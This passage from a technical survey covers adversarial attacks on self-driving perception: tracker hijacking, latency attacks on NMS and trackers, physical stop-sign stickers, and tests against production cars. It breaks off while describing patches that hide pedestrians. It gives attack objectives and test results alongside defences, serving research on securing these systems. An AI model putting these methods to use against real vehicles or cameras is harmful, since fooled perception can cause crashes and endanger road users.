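Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, attacked a common type of tracker, which matches boxes by their overlap. The self-driving systems Apollo and Autoware use the same kind of matching. For each track, a Kalman filter (a method for combining predictions with noisy measurements) keeps an estimate of the object's position and velocity. The tracker handles each new frame in four steps:

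1. It moves every track forward by its velocity, which gives a predicted box.
2. It pairs predicted boxes with the detector's boxes, choosing the pairing with the best overall overlap, measured by IoU.
3. It corrects the position and velocity of each matched track towards the detected box.
4. It starts tracks for new objects and deletes tracks that have gone too long without a match.

A tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found the object in several frames, which filters out brief false boxes. When a track has no match, the tracker continues it along its predicted path for a while, which covers brief misses. For video at 30 frames per second, Jia and colleagues used recommended values of 6 frames to create a track and 60 to delete one.

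To remove an object from this tracker, an object-vanishing attack has to succeed on 60 frames in a row, or 2 seconds at 30 frames per second. If the detector finds the object in one of those frames, the track gets a match and the count starts again. Jia and colleagues therefore put the required success rate at over 59/60, or 98.3 percent. If each frame were independent, an attack with that rate would have a (59/60)⁶⁰, or about 36 percent, chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. A 90 percent chance would take a rate of 99.8 percent per frame. Real failures tend to come in runs, so these figures are only a guide. The highest success rate in the road tests that Jia and colleagues cite was 72 percent, at 30 km/h.

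The protection depends on the settings, and Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems usually use smaller values. They also tested a tracker that deletes a track after 5 missed frames, where a vanishing attack has to last only a sixth of a second. (Some commercial cars also remember a traffic sign after it has left the picture, which makes vanishing attacks on signs harder.)

### Giving a track a false velocity

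Jia and colleagues' attack, tracker hijacking, exploits the correction in step 3. The attacker alters a patch on the back of a vehicle so that the detector stops reporting the real box and reports a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the vehicle's track and gives the track a sideways velocity. If the track drifts far enough, the real box no longer matches it when the attack stops.

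The attacker wants the largest shift $d$ that the tracker will still accept:

$$\max_{d} \; M(b+d,\,k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(b+d,\,k) \le \lambda, \;\; \text{IoU}(b+d,\,\text{patch}) > \gamma$$

Here $b$ is the detected box, $k$ is the track, and $M$ is the mismatch between them, which must stay below the tracker's limit $\lambda$. The second condition keeps the false box over the patch, because a patch most easily affects predictions close to it. The attacker then optimises the patch's pixels with a two-part loss, where one part lowers the score of the real box and the other creates a box with the chosen position and shape. The second part is needed only in the first attacked frame. After that, the attacker can just keep the real box hidden while the track drifts.

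In an invented example, a parked car has a box 100 pixels wide, and the tracker accepts matches with an IoU of at least 0.4, which allows a shift of about 42 pixels. The tracker corrects both position and velocity by half the gap between prediction and detection. In the first attacked frame, the detector reports a box 40 pixels to the right. The track moves 20 pixels and gains a velocity of 20 pixels per frame, so its next predicted box is 40 pixels from the car. If the attack stopped here, the real box would still match and the track would recover. But if the attacker hides the car for one more frame, the following prediction is 60 pixels away and the match fails.

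The hijacked track can then continue for 60 frames, or two seconds, with no object at its position. The tracker needs six detections of the real car to start a new track, so the car is missing from its output for 0.2 seconds. A long deletion time protects against vanishing attacks but also makes a hijacked track last longer.

Jia and colleagues describe two ways to use this. An attacker can make a parked car appear to pull out into the road, which might cause an emergency stop, or make the car ahead appear to leave the lane, which might cause a rear-end crash. The second danger is briefer, since a car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. Jia and colleagues did not simulate the driving decisions that would follow.

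They tested the attack on YOLOv3 with 20 dashcam clips, hand-picked from 100 random ones. They counted an attack as successful if the vehicle's real box no longer matched any existing track after the attack ended. Hijacking took two to three consecutive frames on average. With three attacked frames, it succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with at most 25 percent for a vanishing attack. The vanishing attack's occasional successes came when a vehicle changed direction while the detector was missing it.

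The tests were white-box and digital, and the program could compute a new patch for each frame. A printed patch cannot change between frames or disappear after three frames. If it produced a false box at a constant distance from the car, the track would be in the wrong place, but the filter would soon correct the false velocity. Jia and colleagues expected the method to work with physical patches but left testing this to future work.

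Later attacks aim to confuse the identities of objects. In *F&F Attack*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) make the detector miss objects and produce false boxes. They argue that attacks on the matching step need fewer frames but may have to be designed for one particular tracker. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) explains how false boxes can change an object's identity. The false boxes start new tracks around the object, and when its real box returns, the tracker assigns that box to one of the new tracks.

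### Checking whether motion is plausible

A tracker could reject a match that implies impossible motion. In the example above, if the parked car is 1.8 metres wide, 20 pixels per frame is 10.8 metres per second sideways. The car would have to reach that speed in a thirtieth of a second, an acceleration of more than 30 times gravity. If the tracker rejected the false box, the attack would only hide the car, and the attacker would again need 60 frames.

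An attacker who knows about the check can move the false box more gradually. If the tracker allows a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared and the track follows the false boxes closely, shifting the track by 43 pixels, or 0.77 metres, takes about 0.56 seconds, or 17 frames. Fooling the detector for 17 frames is much harder than fooling it for two or three, but easier than fooling it for 60.

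Setting the limit is also difficult because detected boxes wobble. In the same example, a wobble of one pixel between frames implies an acceleration of about 16 metres per second squared. The check would therefore have to average over several frames, which makes it easier for an attacker to stay within the limit. It would also have to allow for real swerves and for the camera's motion.

Jia and colleagues varied how much the Kalman filter relied on its own predictions, though they did not test a check of this kind. Attacking a single frame succeeded 50 percent of the time with a noise setting of 0.1 and 30 percent with 0.01. The higher setting gives more weight to the predictions, so in this comparison the tracker that relied on them more was easier to hijack. It may also have returned to the real box more slowly.

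Such checks also need the detector's output to arrive on time. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that defences that rely on perception results cannot stop an attack that delays those results.

### Why extra boxes take time

Most attacks on processing time, called latency attacks, target NMS, the step that deletes duplicate boxes. In each round, NMS keeps the highest-scoring box and compares it with all the boxes that remain. If 1,000 boxes lie over one car and overlap heavily, the first round deletes 999 of them after 999 comparisons. If no two boxes overlap enough, NMS deletes nothing and makes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons. For $n$ boxes, the worst case is $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, so doubling the number of boxes roughly quadruples the work.

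Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, found a way to produce boxes that NMS cannot merge. YOLOv3 outputs 10,647 candidate boxes per image, and the attacker raises their scores while shrinking them. Two boxes 100 pixels wide with centres 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS would normally delete one. If both shrink to a width of 20 pixels, they only touch, and NMS keeps them both. The cheapest of the paper's three losses is

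$$f_3 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ (s_i - 1)^2 + \left( \frac{w_i h_i}{WH} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $s_i$ is the score of box $i$, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the image. The sum covers the boxes of the class under attack. The other two losses compare boxes in pairs, which for all of YOLOv3's boxes would mean nearly 57 million pairs.

Daedalus was mainly an attack on accuracy. It raised the share of false boxes in the output to 99.9 percent and reduced mAP to 0. Wang and colleagues also printed the pattern on posters, but Muller and colleagues put the largest delay it caused in the physical world at 0.03 seconds, below the 0.1 seconds they consider acceptable for a self-driving car.

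### Phantom Sponges

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack meant to slow the detector down. The attack uses a universal perturbation built with a three-part loss. The first part raises the scores of boxes below the detector's threshold, the second shrinks the boxes that pass it, and the third tries to preserve the detections of real objects. The paper describes the worst-case time complexity of non-maximum suppression (NMS) as factorial, but it is quadratic in the number of boxes, because the comparisons in successive rounds add rather than multiply.

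Shapira and colleagues created the perturbation using 1,500 driving images and tested it on 500 others. The table gives the results for YOLOv5s, a small one-stage detector.

| Perturbation | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Weaker, preserving real objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Stronger, maximising box count | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

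Going from 80 to 19,200 boxes multiplies the worst-case number of comparisons by about 58,000, but the measured time increased only by a factor of 17. Graphics processors can make many comparisons at once, which probably explains much of the difference.

Shapira and colleagues then ran the stronger version on 15 video clips, using an NVIDIA Quadro T1000 graphics processor and an Intel Core i7-9750H. Average processing time rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds per frame, which lowered the speed from about 40 to 16 frames per second. The paper reports this as a 251 percent increase, but processing time rose by about 152 percent, to 2.5 times its original value.

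This large slowdown came from the version that made the detector miss 82 percent of the original objects on still images. An attacker who can make the detector miss that many objects may not need the slowdown. The version that preserved 77 percent of the objects increased total processing time by 45 percent.

The effect of a delay depends on how the system handles frames it cannot process in time. A camera at 30 frames per second delivers 300 frames in ten seconds, which take 18.7 seconds to process at 62.2 milliseconds each. A system that queues every frame would finish the last one about 8.7 seconds late, while one that drops old frames would stay nearly up to date but process only about half of them.

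One defence is to limit the number of boxes that enter NMS. Shapira and colleagues object that this could remove real objects, and that stopping NMS after a set time would also help the attacker by interrupting detection. The first objection applies less to their own attack than to Daedalus. Their loss does not reward raising a false box's score past the threshold of 0.25, so a limit that keeps the highest-scoring boxes should usually keep a real car with a score of 0.9. Daedalus pushes the scores of false boxes towards 1, so they can displace real ones.

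Faster versions of NMS don't necessarily help. Shapira and colleagues compared a version that handles each class separately with one that handles all classes at once. The two took similar times when all the false boxes belonged to one class. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) argues for NMS that always takes the same time. This would also stop an attacker from learning about the detector by timing it.

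### Larger delays and a failed replication

Later attacks had larger reported effects. According to the survey, the attack in *Overload Latency Attacks on Object Detection for Edge Devices* (2024) increased the time to process an image tenfold. Muller and colleagues say this attack takes three minutes to compute for each image, which rules it out for live video.

Their own attack, DetStorm, uses a projector. The attacker computes patterns in advance for different surfaces, such as roads, cars and buildings. During the attack, a program divides the camera view into these surfaces and combines the matching patterns into one projection. DetStorm increased the number of detected objects by 506 percent on average and delayed results by up to 8.1 seconds. In a simulator running Autoware, delays of 0.27 seconds or more led to collisions. Other light in the scene can make the projection less visible.

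*Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the published attacks on NMS. It tested leading attacks on several kinds of hardware and model formats, including models with lower-precision weights. The attacks did not produce the claimed delays or transfer to other models, and later stages of the system could tolerate the delays they did cause. All three defences it tested worked. Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and Jonathan Petit co-wrote both this paper and the one on DetStorm, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups. The 8.1-second delay is a maximum, and a typical delay on other hardware could be far smaller. A latency figure from one system is therefore a poor guide to the delay on a system with different hardware or software.

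*Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that trains the detector to produce fewer false boxes and takes the hardware into account.

### Detectors without NMS

Recent detectors such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR don't use NMS, so extra boxes don't slow them down. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) showed that extra boxes can still slow the tracker that processes the detector's output. The tracker has to compare every track with every detected box, and false boxes that persist become tracks themselves, which adds work in later frames.

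TrackFlood's loss rewards many boxes with scores above the threshold of 0.25 and a wide spread between their centres, so that they form separate tracks. To make the count of boxes differentiable, the loss converts each box's score to a value between 0 and 1 that rises steeply around the threshold. A score of 0.24 counts as 0.38, 0.26 as 0.62 and 0.90 as 1.

Gu and colleagues built universal perturbations for each detector and tested them on 593 held-out frames of driving video. The detector and tracker ran on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin vehicle computer. Detection time stayed within 1 percent of normal. The table gives total detection and tracking time relative to clean video, and the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline. ByteTrack and OC-SORT are trackers, and each limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, out of 255.

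| Detector and tracker | Limit 8: time | Limit 8: late frames | Limit 32: time | Limit 32: late frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n, ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLOv10-n, OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLO26-n, ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| YOLO26-n, OC-SORT | 1.37× | 0% | 5.09× | 72% |
| RT-DETR-l, ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |
| RT-DETR-l, OC-SORT | 1.11× | 0% | 2.19× | 78% |

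At a perturbation limit of 8, the usual one for faint perturbations, the attack slowed these systems but made no frames late. At 16, with OC-SORT as the tracker, 69 percent of frames were late with YOLO26-n and 17 percent with YOLOv10-n. With ByteTrack, frames were late only at 32. In another test at a limit of 8, RT-DETR's output rose from 22.8 to 65.4 boxes per frame and ByteTrack's time rose from 3.06 to 6.80 milliseconds, but the total time rose only by a factor of 1.22 because the detector takes most of it.

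Many of the false boxes were labelled as objects such as chairs and umbrellas. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a driving system that discards irrelevant classes before tracking would remove some of these boxes. They did not test an attack limited to cars, pedestrians and other relevant classes.

They tested a cap on the number of boxes that reach the tracker. With RT-DETR and ByteTrack, a cap of 10 reduced the slowdown from 1.08 to 1.01 times, but on clean video it let through only 42 percent of the detector's boxes. Losing that many boxes isn't worth the smaller slowdown at the limit of 8, where no frame was late even without the cap. A cap of 40 kept 97 percent of the boxes and hardly changed the slowdown, but it would still bound the tracker's work if an attack produced hundreds of boxes.

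TrackShield, a separate defence by several of the same researchers, works inside the tracker. It limits how many tracks can start during a suspected attack and deletes tracks that are probably false. Gu and colleagues have not yet tested it with detectors that don't use NMS. They also warn that an attacker who knows about a cap could raise the scores of false boxes above those of real ones. The tracker would then run on time but lose real objects.

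## Altered stop signs filmed from a moving car (2017–2025)

Most of the attacks described so far change the image after the camera has recorded it. An attacker who can't reach the camera or the computer that processes its images has to change the scene, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. The pattern must work at every distance and angle from which a passing car films it. In 2017 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether such a pattern could fool an object detector, and experiments largely settled the question. Later tests on production cars showed that fooling a detector often has no effect on the car.

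The dispute began in 2017, when Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs to fool two road-sign classifiers. They either covered a sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign or put small stickers on it. The team photographed the signs from various positions and filmed them from a car. They then cropped each picture to the sign, shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels and gave it to a classifier, which misclassified the altered signs.

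### The objection: a detector finds its own box

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran standard versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Evtimov and colleagues' pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered sign in every picture, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no frame counts because they considered the effect too strong to need significance tests.

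They argued that a car has no use for a classifier of cropped signs, because its camera films whole streets. The experiment would matter for cars only if cropping by the researchers resembled what a detector does, and Lu and colleagues thought it did not. A close crop removes most of the effect of distance. A sign 300 pixels wide and one 50 pixels wide both end up 32 pixels wide, with the stickers in the same place. The classifier therefore never had to deal with the changes in scale that a detector meets as a car approaches. (Evtimov and colleagues had not described their cropping in detail, so Lu and colleagues inferred it from the published pictures.)

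A detector also places its boxes imprecisely. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, a box around a sign 100 pixels wide can be 33 pixels off to one side and still count as correct. If the image inside that box were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the sign would be almost 11 pixels away from its position in a close crop. An adversarial pattern has to work for all such shifts.

Lu and colleagues added that a 32-by-32 image has so few pixels that an attacker needs to change only a small number of them. Each cell in YOLO's grid covers at least 64 by 64 pixels. YOLO also uses the area around a sign, which cropping removes.

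The last argument Lu and colleagues made was theoretical. Classifiers score well in tests, so adversarial images must be rare among ordinary images. But a sign that fools a network from every distance and viewing angle produces a whole family of adversarial images, which varies smoothly with distance and two angles. They saw no reason why a network's errors should follow this pattern, and thought it more likely that cropping had removed the variation.

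Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown an altered sign could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune. Their own test couldn't settle whether detectors were vulnerable, because it used signs that Evtimov and colleagues had designed to fool classifiers. Answering that question required a sign optimised against a detector.

### Expectation over transformation

Lu and colleagues had in effect listed the changes that a printed pattern must survive. Expectation over transformation includes such changes in the search for the pattern. Athalye and Sutskever, among others, developed the technique for image classifiers, and Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted it to Faster R-CNN. The attacker solves

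$$\min_{o'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\Big[ L\big(\theta,\, M_t(x, o'),\, y'\big) \Big] + c\,\|o' - o\|_2^2$$

Here $o$ is a picture of the ordinary sign and $o'$ is the altered version. The attacker samples a background $x$ from a set of photographs $X$, and a transformation $t$ from a set $T$ of shifts, rotations and changes of size. Some versions also vary the lighting. $M_t$ transforms the altered sign and pastes it onto the background. The loss $L$ is small when the detector gives the sign the attacker's chosen label $y'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over backgrounds and transformations. The last term keeps the altered sign similar to the ordinary one. A smaller $c$ makes the pattern more conspicuous but more robust.

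The attacker cannot compute the average over all possible views, so they draw random views at each step and average their gradients. Each pixel in a resized or rotated picture is a weighted average of the original pixels, so the gradient can pass back through $M_t$ to the printed pattern.

For example, one pattern might lower the "stop sign" score to 0.05 at 5 metres but leave it at 0.9 at 10 and 20 metres, an average of 0.62. Another might lower the score to 0.3 at all three distances. The search selects the second pattern, which hides the sign at every distance if the detector's threshold is 0.5. But it would also select a pattern with scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.7 over the second one, because the average is only 0.27, although the sign would be detected at 20 metres. A low average loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the sign stays hidden for the whole approach.

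In Faster R-CNN, several proposals usually cover the same sign, so Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over all of them. Because non-maximum suppression (NMS) gives no useful gradient, they ran the first stage at each step, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and attacked the classification of each one. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

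### Printed signs that fooled a detector

In December 2017, the team behind the stickers announced in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* that they could now fool YOLO. Chen and colleagues objected that the note did not reveal the algorithm and that its video showed only a short-range indoor test.

The same month, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported another detector attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed stop signs while approaching them and took five frames from each of 22 videos. They marked the eight corners of the sign in every frame, which let them paste one pattern into all the frames at the right size, angle and brightness. They then searched for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average "stop sign" score across the training frames. This resembles expectation over transformation, but uses recorded views instead of random ones.

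The patterns almost always worked when pasted into video frames. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 110 frames with one pattern, 10 of 110 with another and 1 of 40 with the most extreme. Lu and colleagues then stuck printed versions to a real sign and drove past it, with an ordinary sign nearby for comparison. Two of the three printed patterns had little effect. Faster R-CNN detected one altered sign in 65 percent of frames, compared with 58 percent for the ordinary sign, and another in 43 percent, compared with 48 percent. It detected the sign with the most extreme pattern in 37 percent of frames, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary sign. The ordinary signs were also smaller, which should have made them harder to detect.

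The extreme pattern succeeded mostly when the sign was in front of trees, where the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the ordinary one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the ordinary one in 80 of 128. At close range against the sky, it found the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames. Lu and colleagues suspected that low contrast with the trees had helped the attack. When they confined the pattern to a small part of the sign, as a sticker would, it worked only occasionally. They concluded that a detector's search for boxes acts as a natural defence.

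Chen and colleagues obtained much stronger results. They made one sign that Faster R-CNN should label "person", one that it should label "sports ball", and one meant to cause an error of any kind. They set up each sign beside a real one in a car park and drove towards them from about 200 feet (61 metres) at 5 to 15 mph, filming through the windscreen with a phone. They counted detections with a confidence of at least 0.3, rather than the software's usual 0.5, which made the test harder for the attacker.

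| Altered sign | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target "person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Target "sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector recognised the altered signs in only one of 1,217 frames, and the real sign next to them in every frame. This is good evidence that one printed pattern can hide a sign from a detector throughout a car's approach, which Lu and colleagues had doubted. However, Chen and colleagues report only one approach for each sign. They also photographed the signs indoors from 15 positions. The "any error" sign was the least reliable there, and Faster R-CNN recognised it as a stop sign in 4 of the 15 photographs. It also recognised all three signs at an angle of 60 degrees, a distortion that the search had not simulated.

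The attack was white-box, and the signs transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran seven of these on the indoor photographs, and six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the "any error" sign. The "person" sign was more effective against some detectors, but Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone still found a stop sign in every photograph of it.

### The stickers, frame by frame

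Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, published the full method behind the earlier note. Their target was YOLOv2, which predicts five boxes in each cell of a 19 by 19 grid, or 1,805 boxes in all. The loss is the highest "stop sign" probability among these boxes:

$$J(x) = \max_{s,\,b} \; P(\text{stop sign} \mid s, b, x)$$

where $s$ is a grid cell, $b$ is one of its boxes and $x$ is the scene. If the highest probability falls below the threshold, every other box does too. As in expectation over transformation, the search minimises the average of this loss over many views, with the sign at random positions and rotations. In early tests without these random positions, the pattern had failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture.

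The search also penalises unprintable colours and differences between neighbouring pixels. Eykholt and colleagues added the second penalty because finely pixelated patterns worked less well from a distance.

They tested a poster covering the whole sign and two rectangular stickers, one above and one below the lettering. They started filming 30 feet (9 metres) away and moved closer until the sign was out of view. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the patterns. The table gives the number of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

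| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLOv2 | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Stickers on part of a sign can therefore fool a detector outdoors, although Lu and colleagues had mostly failed with small patterns. Their doubts still hold up fairly well for Faster R-CNN, which detected the stickered sign in four out of five outdoor frames. The software ignored any box with a confidence below 0.8, which also favoured the attack on Faster R-CNN. With the threshold of 0.3 that Chen and colleagues used, the miss rates would have been the same or lower.

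Eykholt and colleagues don't report how often either detector missed an unaltered sign. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, unaltered signs went undetected in 26 to 52 percent of frames, depending on the test, so the attack may not have caused all of the misses that Eykholt and colleagues report.

Eykholt and colleagues also tried stickers meant to make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. When they put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary.

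### What a per-frame rate means for a car

YOLOv2 missed the stickered sign in 63.5 percent of the 230 frames and found it in the other 84. A car would have noticed the sign if it reacted to a single detection, but not if it needed detections in most frames, so the miss rate is not the chance that a car would miss the sign. Eykholt and colleagues expected real systems to rely on the majority of frames, but they tested the detector alone and left moving vehicles to future work.

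The timing of the misses matters too. If a detector misses a sign in the first 70 of 100 frames and finds it in the last 30, the car learns of it late. If the detector finds it in roughly every third frame, the car learns of it almost at once. Both videos have a miss rate of about 70 percent. (A tracker that bridges short gaps makes the second case harmless.)

A car travelling at 25 mph needs about 21 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, but Eykholt and colleagues started filming only 9 metres from the sign. Their figures therefore don't show whether the detector would have seen the sign while the car still had room to brake gently. They noticed that the attack fails when distance, poor light or a sharp angle keeps the camera from capturing the details of the pattern.

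Some critics questioned whether the attack matters. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes far less expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so a self-driving car must be able to cope with a missing sign. A sign with stickers may stay up longer than one with a bag over it, because drivers can still read it and may take the stickers for graffiti, but a safe car still can't depend on seeing every stop sign.

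### Published attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered signs, including speed limit signs. Few researchers later ran tests on real cars, and those who did each used a single model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The results are anonymous, but the four come from a list of five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers chose three published sign-hiding attacks, RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues' method), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), all of which had already transferred to other detectors in physical tests. No code was available, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice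 from the original developers. They computed the patterns on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogate models because the cars' software is secret.

Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, including one that recognises both. This gives five pairs of car and sign, which make 30 combinations when tested with three attacks and two surrogates. Wang and colleagues tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

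Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked: RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but neither hid the speed limit sign from it. The other three cars recognised every altered sign. FTE failed in all ten of its combinations, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial car.

The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer between detectors in the original papers. The original results also predicted individual cases poorly. RP2 had transferred in only 18.9 percent of frames, but the version computed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from the one vulnerable car in all three runs, while the version computed on YOLOv5 never hid it.

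Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes all sales by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four, so the estimate depends on each brand using the same system in all its models.

### A car that remembers the sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed an ordinary sign to each parked car for one to three seconds and then hid it. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars keep a detected sign and its location in memory until they have passed that point, however long this takes, whereas a tracker typically drops an undetected object within about three seconds.

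To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to succeed during the whole approach. An attack that hides the sign throughout one half of the approach and fails throughout the other has an average success rate of 50 percent, but the car still detects the sign on every approach. An attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once during the approach, because the car remembers the sign.

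Wang and colleagues turned this into an estimate of how often a hiding attack fools the whole system:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_i\big)^{\frac{d}{n v t}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance at which the detector normally first sees the sign. This distance is divided into $n$ equal stretches, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack hides the sign. A car travelling at speed $v$ that needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign has $d/(vt)$ chances to memorise it. With five chances and a success rate of 0.5 at each, the attack hides the sign from the car with a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3 percent. A false-sign attack with the same rate succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent.

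They applied the formula to printed stop signs and optimised each attack directly against the detector they tested it on. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
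| Average over all distances | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| SysHA | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, then failed in most frames as the car came closer. Eykholt and colleagues observed the opposite, that distance weakens the attack. The results differ perhaps because YOLOv2, the target in both cases, has trouble detecting small signs even when they are unaltered. At 25 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 11 percent if the car needs one second to memorise a sign, and about 1 percent if it needs half a second. The 6.6 percent in the table is an average over three speeds and a range of memorisation times up to one second.

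The formula treats the chances as independent and assumes that the probability of a sign staying hidden for a whole chance equals the share of frames in which it is hidden. If a car stored a sign in memory after a single detection, attacks would succeed even less often.

Memory alone doesn't explain the results on the four cars. The vulnerable car had a memory for stop signs, but RP2 and SIB still kept it from detecting one. The other car that recognises stop signs had no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, probably because patterns computed on YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN didn't transfer to its detector. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one possible major factor.

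### False signs

If memory helps false-sign attacks, they should be more dangerous to production cars than hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Its method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image diffusion model to make images that look like advertising logos or graffiti but that a detector classifies as a stop sign or speed limit sign. DiffSign fooled the sign recognition of cars from two leading brands in 97 percent of tests, across two types of sign and several positions.

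Memory is unlikely to be the only reason for this high rate. In physical tests on ordinary detectors, DiffSign succeeded 83.3 percent of the time, about 4.9 times as often as SIB, so the pattern's design also made a large difference. In a driving simulation, DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the earlier attacks never did.

A false sign doesn't always stop a car. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and tested it on a self-driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator. When they put the flower on a signpost at the size of a real sign, the car stopped. On one pedestrian's T-shirt, the flower shifted the program's perception model towards "stop sign", but the car didn't stop in any of 10 runs. Splitting a larger flower between two stationary pedestrians also failed to stop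 the car. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in view, the car stopped fully in up to half of the runs.

In these simulations the false sign had to stay in view, whereas the formula from Wang and colleagues is based on the assumption that one detection is sufficient if it lasts long enough for the system to memorise the sign. Wang's team studied production cars, which display signs to a human driver. The simulated program has to decide whether to brake, and it may not store signs in the same way.

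## Printed patterns that hide people and cars (2019–2026)

Designing a pattern to hide people is harder than designing one for stop signs, which all look nearly the same, because people differ in clothes, build, pose and the direction they face. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres that can hide the person holding it from YOLOv2. They knew of no earlier attack of this kind on such a varied class of objects. Later researchers used other search methods to make patterns that hide people, and extended the idea to cars. In August 2026 a security researcher tried one such pattern on a commercial surveillance camera.

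Patches against detectors already existed in 2019. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes one that makes the detector miss every object, wherever the patch is placed in the image. It cut YOLO's mAP from 65.70 to 0.02 percent. Thys and colleagues wanted a patch that a person could carry past a camera.

### Searching over the pixels

Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians from the Inria dataset and recorded a box around each person it found. They pasted the current patch onto the centre of every box, ran the detector again, and adjusted the patch's pixels along the gradient that lowered the detector's scores. Because the detector supplies the boxes, an attacker can use unlabelled footage from the place where the patch will be worn. Thys and colleagues expected such footage to give a stronger patch for that place, but they did not test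 this.

The loss has three terms:

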